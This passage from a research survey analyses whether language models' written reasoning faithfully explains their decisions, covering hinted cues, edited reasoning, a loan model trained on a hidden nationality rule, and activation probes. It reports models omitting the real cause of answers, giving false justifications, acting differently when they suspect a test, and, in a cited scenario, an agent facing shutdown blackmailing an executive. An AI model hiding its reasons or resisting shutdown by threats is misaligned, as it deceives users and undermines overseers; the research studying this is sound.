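### A 30-point effect that no explanation mentions

Suppose a model recommends supplier A or supplier B in response to many prompts. A random half of the prompts contain a line of metadata that marks A as the preferred answer. Everything else, including the description of A's quality, is the same.

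| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | 40% | 70% |
| Explanation praises A's quality | 42% | 66% |
| Explanation mentions the line | 0% | 0% |

The cue raises recommendations of A by 30 percentage points. A mediation analysis with only the stated reasons as mediators can't attribute any of this increase to mentions of the cue, because the model never mentions it and a regression can't estimate a slope for a variable that never changes. Praise for quality does vary, so the analysis can attribute the increase to that instead.

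Suppose the network chooses a supplier first and then writes a reason to match. It praises A's quality in 90 percent of the runs in which it will recommend A and in 10 percent of the others, which produces the figures in the table. The explanation appears before the recommendation, so the order looks right for mediation. Path *a* is 0.66 − 0.42 = 0.24, and path *b*, estimated among prompts with the same cue status, is 0.77. The indirect effect is their product, about 18.5 points. Quality therefore appears to mediate 62 percent of the effect, although the praise influenced none of the recommendations.

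The other 11.5 points are the direct effect. If the model had praised A's quality equally often with and without the line, *a* would be zero and the direct effect would be all 30 points. That estimate would be correct, but it wouldn't show how the cue worked.

A different process could produce the same table. The metadata might make the model praise A's quality more, and that praise might then sway the recommendation. About 18 of the 30 points would then actually come from the metadata's effect on the praise, and the explanation would be right about quality but leave out why the model rated it so highly. Only changing the praise by hand would distinguish the two processes.

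This example is unusually favourable to the analyst, who knows about the cue and randomised it. If the metadata line appeared in some prompts without anyone noticing, it would raise both the praise and the recommendations, as the unmeasured wording *U* did in the earlier three-mechanism example. The estimate of *b* would then be too high in a study of any other treatment that changed how often the model praised A.

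*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests a realistic case in which Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview candidates whose résumés are identical except for names that suggest different ethnicities and genders. The decisions differed most between Black women and white men, but models virtually never mention such biases in their reasoning. They give other reasons, such as that a candidate is overqualified. If a name makes the model more likely to write "overqualified", an analysis of stated reasons could correctly find that this judgement led to rejections and still miss the name's influence.

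*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for similar problems without planting a cue. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and changes its reasoning each time to justify it. Reasoning models did better than others but weren't entirely faithful.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a cue. A network runs many computations at once, so any account in a few sentences has to leave some out. An account that doesn't mention the cue may be incomplete but otherwise accurate.

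They first measured how often three small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, omitted the cue, and found rates of at least 80 percent in every case. Then they sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90 percent with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50 percent. When the cue was metadata or black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

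This is weak evidence that the omissions are only a matter of compression. A model that mentions the cue in a random 13 percent of its attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every cue, but a low enough starting rate could explain the flat curves. If the model mentions a cue in 0.1 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only 1.6 percent. A mediation study usually has one report for each decision, so it depends on whether that report mentions the cue.

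Their mediation analysis is stronger. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the cue, but that didn't mention the cue, and pasted it into the prompt without the cue. The resulting rise in the probability of the cued answer is the natural indirect effect, with the written reasoning as the mediator. To measure the natural direct effect, they added the cue to the prompt but kept the reasoning written without it. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. Metadata affected the answer mostly directly, while black squares affected it mostly through the reasoning. Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning from different points and likewise found that an unmentioned cue usually changed it gradually.

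So the cue sometimes acts through the text, contrary to the simple reading of Turpin and colleagues' result. But the text can affect the answer without accurately explaining how the model reached it. Suppose the network leans towards B because of the professor and then writes a one-sided case for B. Pasting that case into another prompt will make B more likely there too, even if the model had settled on B before writing anything. (Probes can sometimes detect a model's answer that early.)

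Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, defend the stricter standard. (Zaman and Srivastava were responding to a 2025 version.) They require written reasoning to meet four conditions before it counts as a faithful explanation. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, the reasoning must include all the critical causes, and it must be sound. They accept that a faithful explanation can leave out most of the network's computation, and that tests with cues can overstate unfaithfulness. But they still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous when people rely on the reasoning. They estimate that 21.7 percent of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning make claims that depend on its being faithful.

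The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues list completeness as one of the conditions that an unmentioned cue violates, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also calls this a completeness violation. Both sides want researchers to test the reasoning causally, but they disagree about whether an account that omits an important cause can still be called faithful. In the supplier example, it's hard to see how an explanation of the recommendation could leave out a 30-point influence and still match the factors that produced it. The omission doesn't show whether the praise for quality was also false.

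### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) varies how hard the cue is to use. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suspected that models didn't mention the standard cues because they could use them without writing anything. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B math problems they couldn't solve, along with 131 different clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others required a calculation or a brainteaser. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and a special prompt made the models use the clues reliably.

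In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to work the clue out. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) reports a similar contrast across 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed a cue without acknowledging it was well above baseline for simple cues but close to baseline for complex ones.

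METR's near-perfect result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful because the calculation is visible. When models had to acknowledge the clue to pass, they failed fairly often, even with complex clues. The dream story is good enough to show how the model got its number, but it gives a false account of why the model chose that number.

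METR also built a detector that read only the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and classified whether the model had used a clue. It flagged 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those without one. Gema and colleagues had much less success with preferences. Their GPT-5.6 monitor ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one only 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Access to the written reasoning improved this by at most 2 percentage points.

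The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model that can't solve a problem has to get the answer from the clue, and if the clue is difficult, the work of decoding it appears in the model's written reasoning. A recommendation can be plausibly justified either way, and the model can favour the one its user would like without working anything out. Most mediation studies of self-ratings use decisions that are more like these recommendations. A model can choose to punish an unfair split without writing anything first, so METR's result gives little assurance that the model's report will include the deciding influence.

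## Editing the written reasoning and measuring the change in the answer

A researcher can replace a model's written reasoning with another text and have the model answer again, but can't set the model's anger to a chosen value. Replacing the reasoning avoids the main weakness of the regression method, because the question and the model stay the same, so any change in the answer beyond sampling noise comes from the text.

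*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses such replacements to apply Pearl's definitions to written reasoning. One of its questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The reasoning is that Poseidon is god of the sea and Vulcan god of fire, which supports "no". GPT-4 then wrote a variant about Neptune, a Roman sea god, for which the reasoning supports "yes".

| | Reasoning about Vulcan | Reasoning about Neptune |
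|---|---|---|
| Question about Vulcan | Original run | Gives the indirect effect |
| Question about Neptune | Gives the direct effect | Gives the total effect |

The indirect effect is the change in the answer when only the reasoning changes, and the direct effect is the change when only the question changes. Both are measured from the original run, so they need not add up to the total effect.

### Early tests on free-form reasoning

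A year earlier, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had tested whether answers depend on written reasoning at all. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and a model with 175 billion parameters, and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
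- They replaced all of it with dots.
- They had a language model reword the beginning.

The effect of cutting the reasoning varied widely between tasks. On three sets of science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent on algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against information hidden in the phrasing. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of a 175-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model could answer without it.

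If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is deleted, the model didn't need the text to reach it. Lanham and colleagues note that the text could still be a correct account of the model's reasoning, and that they had no separate way to find out how the model reasoned. Their tests cover only how the text affects the answer. Measuring an indirect effect requires replacing the reasoning with the text that a different treatment would have produced, and a row of dots doesn't meet that requirement.

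Paul and colleagues did use such replacements. They measured both effects as a fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (StrategyQA) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

They report that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 percent of the time when its reasoning was replaced, and conclude that models don't reliably use their reasoning. The mathematics results suggest another explanation. GPT-4 often treated the substituted steps as wrong and wrote correct ones instead. A person who finds someone else's calculation in their notes should do the same, and it wouldn't mean that they normally ignore their notes. A small indirect effect can therefore come from a model that ignores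 its reasoning or from one that checks it.

### Checklists that determine the answer

When researchers edit free-form reasoning, it's often unclear what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks in which a model fills in a structure that strictly determines the decision. In the grading task, the model marks up to eight statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the number marked true. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven statements true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one mark to false, pasted the checklist back in as the model's own output, and had the model write only the grade. It wrote 6, the correct grade for the edited checklist.

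They did this with 12 models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The other tasks were checking a claim through yes-or-no questions, checking a statement about a table through a formal query, and predicting the output of a short program through a record of its variables. These are the averages of the 12 models' published scores:

| Task | Decision matches the model's own structure | Matches the edited structure | Matches both |
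|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues subtract the rate for "both" from the rate for the model's own structure. The average gap is 7 points for table checking and 18 to 24 points for the other tasks. They take this gap as a sign that apparent faithfulness is fragile.

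This measure overstates the effect of editing. The gap can never be negative, because a decision that matches both structures also matches the model's own. Suppose a model adds up checklists correctly 80 percent of the time, makes its errors at random, and treats edited and unedited checklists alike. It would match its own structure 80 percent of the time and both structures 64 percent of the time, a gap of 16 points with no resistance to edits. It is fairer to compare the match rate for the model's own structures with the rate for edited ones. By that comparison, editing made a small difference in grading, lowered the match rate by about 15 points in fact-checking and 16 in program output, and raised it by 19 in table checking, perhaps because the models' own queries were often faulty.

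Some individual results are too large for random slips to explain. On program output, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that matched its own record 74 percent of the time and the edited record only 17 percent. For example, one function in this task adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the record gives the intermediate value as 4, and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, a model that follows the record should answer 14. But the code is still in the prompt, and a capable model can work out directly from it that the right answer to the original question is 8. The result shows that the record doesn't control the output when it conflicts with the code. It is harder to say whether the model used the record before the researchers altered it.

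Models followed edits that corrupted a correct structure more often than edits that repaired a wrong one. Somov and colleagues conclude that disrupting an answer is easier than correcting it. However, the two kinds of edit apply to different items. Only items the model got wrong can be repaired, and those are probably harder than the ones it got right.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of this kind of selection by editing the reasoning in arithmetic problems. GLM-5.3's answers followed the edits 7.4 percentage points more often on problems it had originally solved than on all problems together. Pan and Pan show that this gap equals the covariance between solving a problem and following the edit, divided by the share of problems solved. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model solves 90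 percent of those and follows 90 percent of the edits to them. For the hard half, both figures are 50 percent, and within each half solving and following are unrelated. The model then follows 70 percent of edits overall but about 76 percent on problems it solved, because most of those are easy. Difficulty could produce at least some of the asymmetry in the checklist experiments in the same way.

In another version, the models copied the structure into a call to an external tool, which computed the final decision. The gap fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task, though two small models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points in grading. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Somov and colleagues report different gaps without the tool. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, that gap is 41 points in their main results and 63 in the tool comparison.

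The researchers take the improvement as evidence that much of the problem was difficulty with the last step, such as adding up the marks. But the tool also prevents the model from overruling the checklist, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. If a doctor or teacher needs to correct a checklist and have the decision follow, a program should compute the decision. Telling the model to trust the checklist above everything else was much less reliable. With that instruction, Qwen-3 8B's rate of matching both structures rose from 52 to 63 percent in grading but fell from 31 to 21 percent in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that follow the edits raised the grading rate to 73 percent but left fact-checking at 29 percent.

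### Text the model would not have written

An edited checklist still looks like one the model might have filled in, but free-form reasoning is harder to imitate. Paul and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the reasoning matters. ChatGPT's indirect effect on the everyday-knowledge questions was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. For causal understanding, the effect fell from 21.1 to 4.6. In mathematics, the source made almost no difference.

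Macar and colleagues call an edit *off-policy* if the model would be unlikely to write that text at that point, and *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it. To make an on-policy edit, they cut the reasoning off at a sentence, let the model write many alternative next sentences, and choose ones with the meaning they want, such as doubt or concern about ethics. The model continues from the chosen sentence.

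They compared on-policy sentences with sentences from other sources in a scenario where a company is about to shut down an AI agent, and the agent has found emails showing that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage this blackmail had little effect on how often it occurred. Sentences taken from other models, or from another run of the same model, also had little effect. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely.

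Random sampling makes this a fair comparison of sentences, but it can't show that the *doubt* prevented the blackmail. A sentence that the model writes to express doubt at that point may also mention another plan, such as asking for a meeting, and that plan could be the cause instead. The methods also differed less in the text right around the edit than in the final results. In the blackmail scenario, the plan changed there after 67 percent of on-policy edits and after 62 to 65 percent of edits made with the other methods.

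Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models are only slightly able to detect changes to their own reasoning, and that they detect changes to other models' reasoning about as well. This weakens one possible explanation, that models notice the tampering. But a sentence that doesn't fit could still have little influence even if the model can't report that someone inserted it.

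Handwritten edits can also have large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared almost every time. The researchers then began the model's reasoning with a statement that it must avoid Einstein, giving either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a milder one (pseudoscientists have co-opted his name). Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often.

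The difference may come from the content of the inserted text. "I must avoid Einstein" is practically an instruction, whereas a sentence about the ethics of blackmail is one consideration among many, and later sentences can outweigh it. The effect of one inserted sentence is therefore weak evidence of how much the model's reasoning affects its answers in general.

Hao and colleagues also asked the models why they had left the name out. The models acknowledged the inserted reasoning in 1 to 18 percent of cases when it gave the absurd reason, and in 14 to 71 percent when it gave the milder one. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to include a range of fields. In these runs, the inserted reasoning was a cause of the answer, and the later explanation was wrong about it. Evidence that one verbal report influences a decision therefore doesn't make another report of the same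 decision more reliable.

### Thoughts that come back

The model may write a deleted sentence again. Macar and colleagues therefore measure *resilience*, the number of times they have to remove a sentence and resample before its content stops reappearing. They then compare the final decisions in runs where the content never reappeared with those in runs that contained the original sentence.

In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation were the least resilient kind of sentence in all four models and stopped reappearing after about one to four removals. Their absence changed the distribution of decisions by only 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If two outcomes were equally likely, a value of 0.002 would mean a shift of about three percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the decision.

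The method itself may explain part of the result for plans. A run in which no plan to threaten the executive ever appears is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever kept the plan from returning. The researchers removed the sentence, but the model's later sampling determined which runs stayed free of it, so these runs are no longer a random selection. The result for self-preservation is more convincing because even this selection hardly changed the outcome. That result applies only to the written sentences, though, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that something in the network could favour self-preservation without appearing in the text.

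The same distinction matters for statements such as "this looks like a test". Researchers worry that models behave better when they treat a prompt as a possible test, and often count such statements as a warning sign. In 2026, a team inserted or removed these statements in the reasoning of eight open-weight models, on 500 prompts each about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They compared each insertion with an unrelated remark about the model's own thinking at the same place, to control for the effect of inserting any text.

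When the researchers inserted the statement about a third of the way through, the effect was at most 0.06 in Cohen's ω (0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium). Removing statements that the models had written themselves had an effect of at most 0.12. Inserting the statement at the very start had more effect. On political questions, it moved 11.3 percentage points of answers towards taking no side (ω = 0.27). The researchers infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. An early sentence may also have more effect simply because more of the reasoning comes after it.

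These figures are averages over the models, so some of the changes cancelled out. GPT-OSS-120B moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers on the political questions, while other models moved towards neutrality. On the safety and alignment prompts, the models already rarely misbehaved, which left little room for improvement. Removing the statements was also difficult, because models kept writing that they might be in a test, and the researchers often reached their limit of 20 attempts. We would expect this if an internal state produced the statements and survived their deletion. The experiment gives good evidence that the written statement usually has little effect, but a model could recognise a test and act on it without writing it down.

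### A hint spread through the reasoning

An influence that the written reasoning never mentions can still affect what the reasoning says. Macar and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions, with a hint towards a wrong answer, to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and selected 40 questions where the hint worked. For each, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

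The more of the text they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually, and no single sentence accounted for most of the increase. The researchers call this *nudged reasoning*. They argue that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often in hinted reasoning.

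We can't tell from the rising curve alone how much the hint contributed. The researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and any argument for an answer probably becomes more persuasive as more of it appears. To isolate the hint's effect, we would need the same curve for reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

A cue can also change the written reasoning in a way that makes the cued answer less likely. Zaman and Srivastava found this for a metadata cue when they repeated their mediation analysis on Qwen-3-32B. Because the indirect effect is negative in this case, a single figure for the share of the cue's effect that runs through the reasoning would be misleading.

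In the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues also ran an ordinary mediation regression, with the presence of various kinds of sentence as mediators. On average, these sentences accounted for 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men. This figure comes from comparing runs, not from editing them, so it has the usual weaknesses of regression. Such correlations can be misleading. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time, but their resampling showed that its own effect was tiny, because the earlier text had already made rejection almost certain.

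### Reasoning that carries the effect and gives the wrong reason

The hardest case to interpret comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study of loan decisions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning and then recommend approval or rejection. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American one. After training, it followed this rule on about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications.

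The model's written reasoning mentioned nationality in 43.9 percent of cases, usually while summarising the application, but never gave it as a factor. Instead, the assessment of the applicant's finances changed with nationality. For example, two applications were identical except for nationality, and in both the applicant spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model wrote that this was a minor concern for the Canadian but that the American had a high risk of default.

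The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning, and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have changed if the model had read the answer straight from the prompt. By the definitions of mediation, most of nationality's effect went through the written reasoning, and only about 15 percent of recommendations changed in direct response to the prompt.

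The model may have weighed the finances with a bias, or it may have settled on a rejection as soon as it read "American", written a case for rejection, and then taken the final word from that case. The reasoning often ends with a statement of whether the applicant is likely to repay, so the model can produce its recommendation by doing little more than copying. On the second explanation, the written reasoning stores the decision, and using it would be easier than finding one word in the application again.

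*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises the same problem for models that choose a direction of travel from images. If substituted reasoning contains the words "turn right" and the model turns right, the model may have followed the argument or just repeated the words. The paper proposes a control that edits the model's own reasoning about the actual scene so that it is plausible but wrong. This makes copying less likely, but it can't show whether the original reasoning accurately described how the model decided.

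Two follow-ups to the loan experiment show limits to the model's reliance on its written reasoning. When the model could add to the frozen reasoning before deciding, 75 percent of recommendations stayed the same. In one case, it added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and approved a loan it had rejected. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new one, only about 37 percent stayed the same. The original decision seems to be stored throughout the text. But both accounts predict this, since a model that weighs the evidence with a bias and a model that writes excuses would each write new text to suit the new nationality. The 85 percent might also fall with longer training. Nationality in the prompt predicts the reward more reliably than the reasoning does, so the model might learn to bypass its reasoning altogether.

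Freezing the reasoning tests whether the text influences the recommendation. Checking whether the text is accurate requires looking at the finances it cites. The researchers drew each applicant's income and expenses at random, independently of nationality, and the recommendations still followed nationality almost perfectly. A different income or a smaller deficit could therefore have changed very few recommendations. Most of the effect of nationality on the recommendation passed through the model's remarks about money, but those remarks were wrong about why the model recommended a loan for one applicant and not another.

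## Probing internal activations for the decision and for the report

The text alone couldn't show whether the loan model decided on a rejection as soon as it read "American". If it did, its activations at that point should contain some trace of the decision, which researchers can look for by training a probe.

### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To find weights for anger, a researcher could collect activations from a few hundred angry and calm texts and fit a logistic regression that predicts each text's label. A simpler method, the difference of means, subtracts the average vector for calm texts from the average for angry ones and uses the result as the weights. The probe's score measures how far a new activation lies in the angry direction.

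An activation vector in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so a logistic probe trained on 500 examples could fit even random labels perfectly. Researchers therefore test probes on held-out examples. They often report the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that should stay silent about 87 percent of the time, so a probe that always predicted silence would be about 87 percent accurate.

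A probe that has memorised individual words can still do well on held-out data if the same words appear in the training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label. A probe that also does well on this task is good at memorising words, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about what the activations encode.

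In the punishment game, a probe trained on fair and unfair splits might only detect the numbers 20 and 10. Training it on angry and calm texts about other subjects would be better, but it might still respond to the anger of the player who got 10 points. Martorell and Bianchi cite a study in which emotion probes tracked the emotions of any character in the text.

### Information the network doesn't use

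Even a well-tested probe shows only that the information is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of it may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested an image model that counts objects and found that probes could read the count from final-layer activations at the positions that contained objects, even though those activations had no influence on the output. In the middle layers, activations at the same positions did influence the output, but probes could barely read the count from them.

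In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and examined a truth probe on the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation vector as a sum of a few recurring features. Of the 100 features that most closely matched the probe's direction, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features only on the probe's list changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent.

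Some of this gap arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2 percent versus 8.5 percent. A probe's direction can therefore contain some features the model uses and many it hardly uses.

### A probe score as the mediator

A researcher could replace the model's rating with a probe score in the three regressions. The probe doesn't require asking the model about emotion, so it causes no reactivity. Its score never enters the model's context, so it can't influence the decision the way a written rating could. The score also doesn't depend on which numbers the model tends to write.

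However, probing still only observes the mediator. In the three-mechanism example, a probe that exactly recovered the state behind the report would give a proportion mediated of 100 percent, as the correction for measurement error did. That result is correct for readout but wrong for common input.

A probe score taken at the end of the prompt is the same in every run of that prompt, so sampling can't vary it randomly as it can a written rating. The score varies only between prompts, and the differences between prompts can affect the decision in other ways.

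The choice of training labels also matters. If a researcher trains a probe to predict punishment and then uses its score as the mediator of punishment, they will almost certainly find mediation, because training fits the probe to whatever varies with punishment.

### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning. They tested five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question, with 500 training and 500 test examples for each. The probe used the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token of the prompt. These are averages over the five models:

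| Task | Accuracy gained from written reasoning | AUC of the probe | Range of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 9.4 points | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 |

A high AUC doesn't prove that the model has already settled on its answer, because an answer can be predictable before the reasoning determines it. Cox and colleagues suspect that their probes detect a general concept, such as "implausible", rather than a stored answer. Such a concept could lead to the answer through the reasoning. The models seldom changed their answer when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, which is better evidence for an early decision.

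The researchers also steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it was writing. This flipped over half of the answers. Random directions of the same size flipped fewer, though their effect levelled off near 50 percent, as we'd expect if they had reduced the model to guessing.

The steering started at the token after the colon and continued through the answer, so this experiment never changed the activation that the probe had read. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer while the model is writing, but not that the state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

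When steering produced a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it and sometimes wrote true statements that didn't support it. Cox and colleagues argue that in the second case the answer must have bypassed the written reasoning. That seems right for the steered runs, but the steering also acted directly on the answer, so an unsteered model's answers may not bypass its reasoning.

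If the state before the reasoning determines the answer, it is a common cause of the text and the answer. A regression with the text as mediator would then credit the text with an effect it didn't have. Controlling for the early probe score wouldn't fix this, because that score is measured after the treatment. Replacing the text, as in the editing experiments, still measures the text's own effect.

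The probes' early predictions were worst on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues argue that models work out these answers while writing, since reasoning helps most on this task. Their figures support this only in part. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did far better. On logical deduction, the probe for Gemma 2 9B did best, though that model gained the most from reasoning (from 65 to 90 percent correct), and the probe for Gemma 2 2B did worst, though that model gained nothing. If a small model is often guessing, its answers are hard for any probe to predict, which may account for some of the pattern.

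Larger reasoning models show a clearer contrast. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through their reasoning by using probes, forcing the model to answer immediately, or having another model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the other model's predictions were. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

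Linear probes on a single token failed in this experiment. The researchers used attention probes instead, which learn how much weight to give each token in the reasoning.

Experiments that interrupt the reasoning and demand an answer also give mixed results. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that the answer often stops changing early and that much of the reasoning comes afterwards. On school arithmetic, however, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two Qwen 2.5 models gradually approached the right answer as they wrote more steps. Mendi and Bent found that Qwen3-8B's choice between speaking and staying silent became decodable during its reasoning. They warn that a probe at the end of the reasoning may only detect a conclusion the model has already written down.

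Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable is the closest of these tasks to the punishment game, and the early probes were nearly perfect on it. It is therefore quite possible that a model's decision about punishment is fixed before it writes anything.

### What a mood rating measures

Researchers can also use probes to check the ratings. Martorell and Bianchi built their probes by telling models to be, for example, happy or sad while answering neutral questions, and then comparing the average activations. They then recorded 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation.

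| State | Association of rating with probe before the question | After the question | Change in rating over ten turns | Change in probe score over ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | +0.70 points | −0.63 SD |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | +0.86 points | −0.51 SD |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.46 points | −0.33 SD |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.30 points | +0.64 SD |

Each association is the change in the rating, in standard deviations (SD), for a one-SD increase in the probe score, after removing the general drift over turns. In that drift, models rated themselves happier as the conversation went on, while the probe score moved towards sadness.

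In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi concluded that ratings do track these states. They reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between the ratings and the probe score before the question in LLaMA 3.2 3B. In the new analysis, the associations for that model are 0.01 to 0.06. The old correlations included drift and lasting differences between conversations. A cheerful topic could raise both the rating and the probe score without one depending on the other, which may explain part of the change.

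The ratings weren't specific to the state the model was asked about either. The probe for that state had the strongest association with the rating in 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, compared with 8 expected by chance. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

Steering the same model from sad to happy only before the question lowered its wellbeing rating by 0.01 points, while steering from the question onwards raised it by 0.47. The rating seems to measure a state that exists once the model is preparing its answer. Even the rating's association with the later probe score is hard to interpret, because the network computes the rating digit at the same position where that score is taken. The probe may partly detect whether the model is about to output a high or low number.

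Martorell and Bianchi use the probability-weighted average of the ten digits as the rating, which captures more information from the answer than a single digit. For wellbeing, this average correlated at 0.44 with the probe after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit and 0.31 for a sampled one. But the weak associations with the earlier state were all calculated with this average, so measuring the answer better doesn't solve that problem. For the punishment game, a probe score from a run with no emotion question would be a better candidate mediator.

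### Putting activations into words

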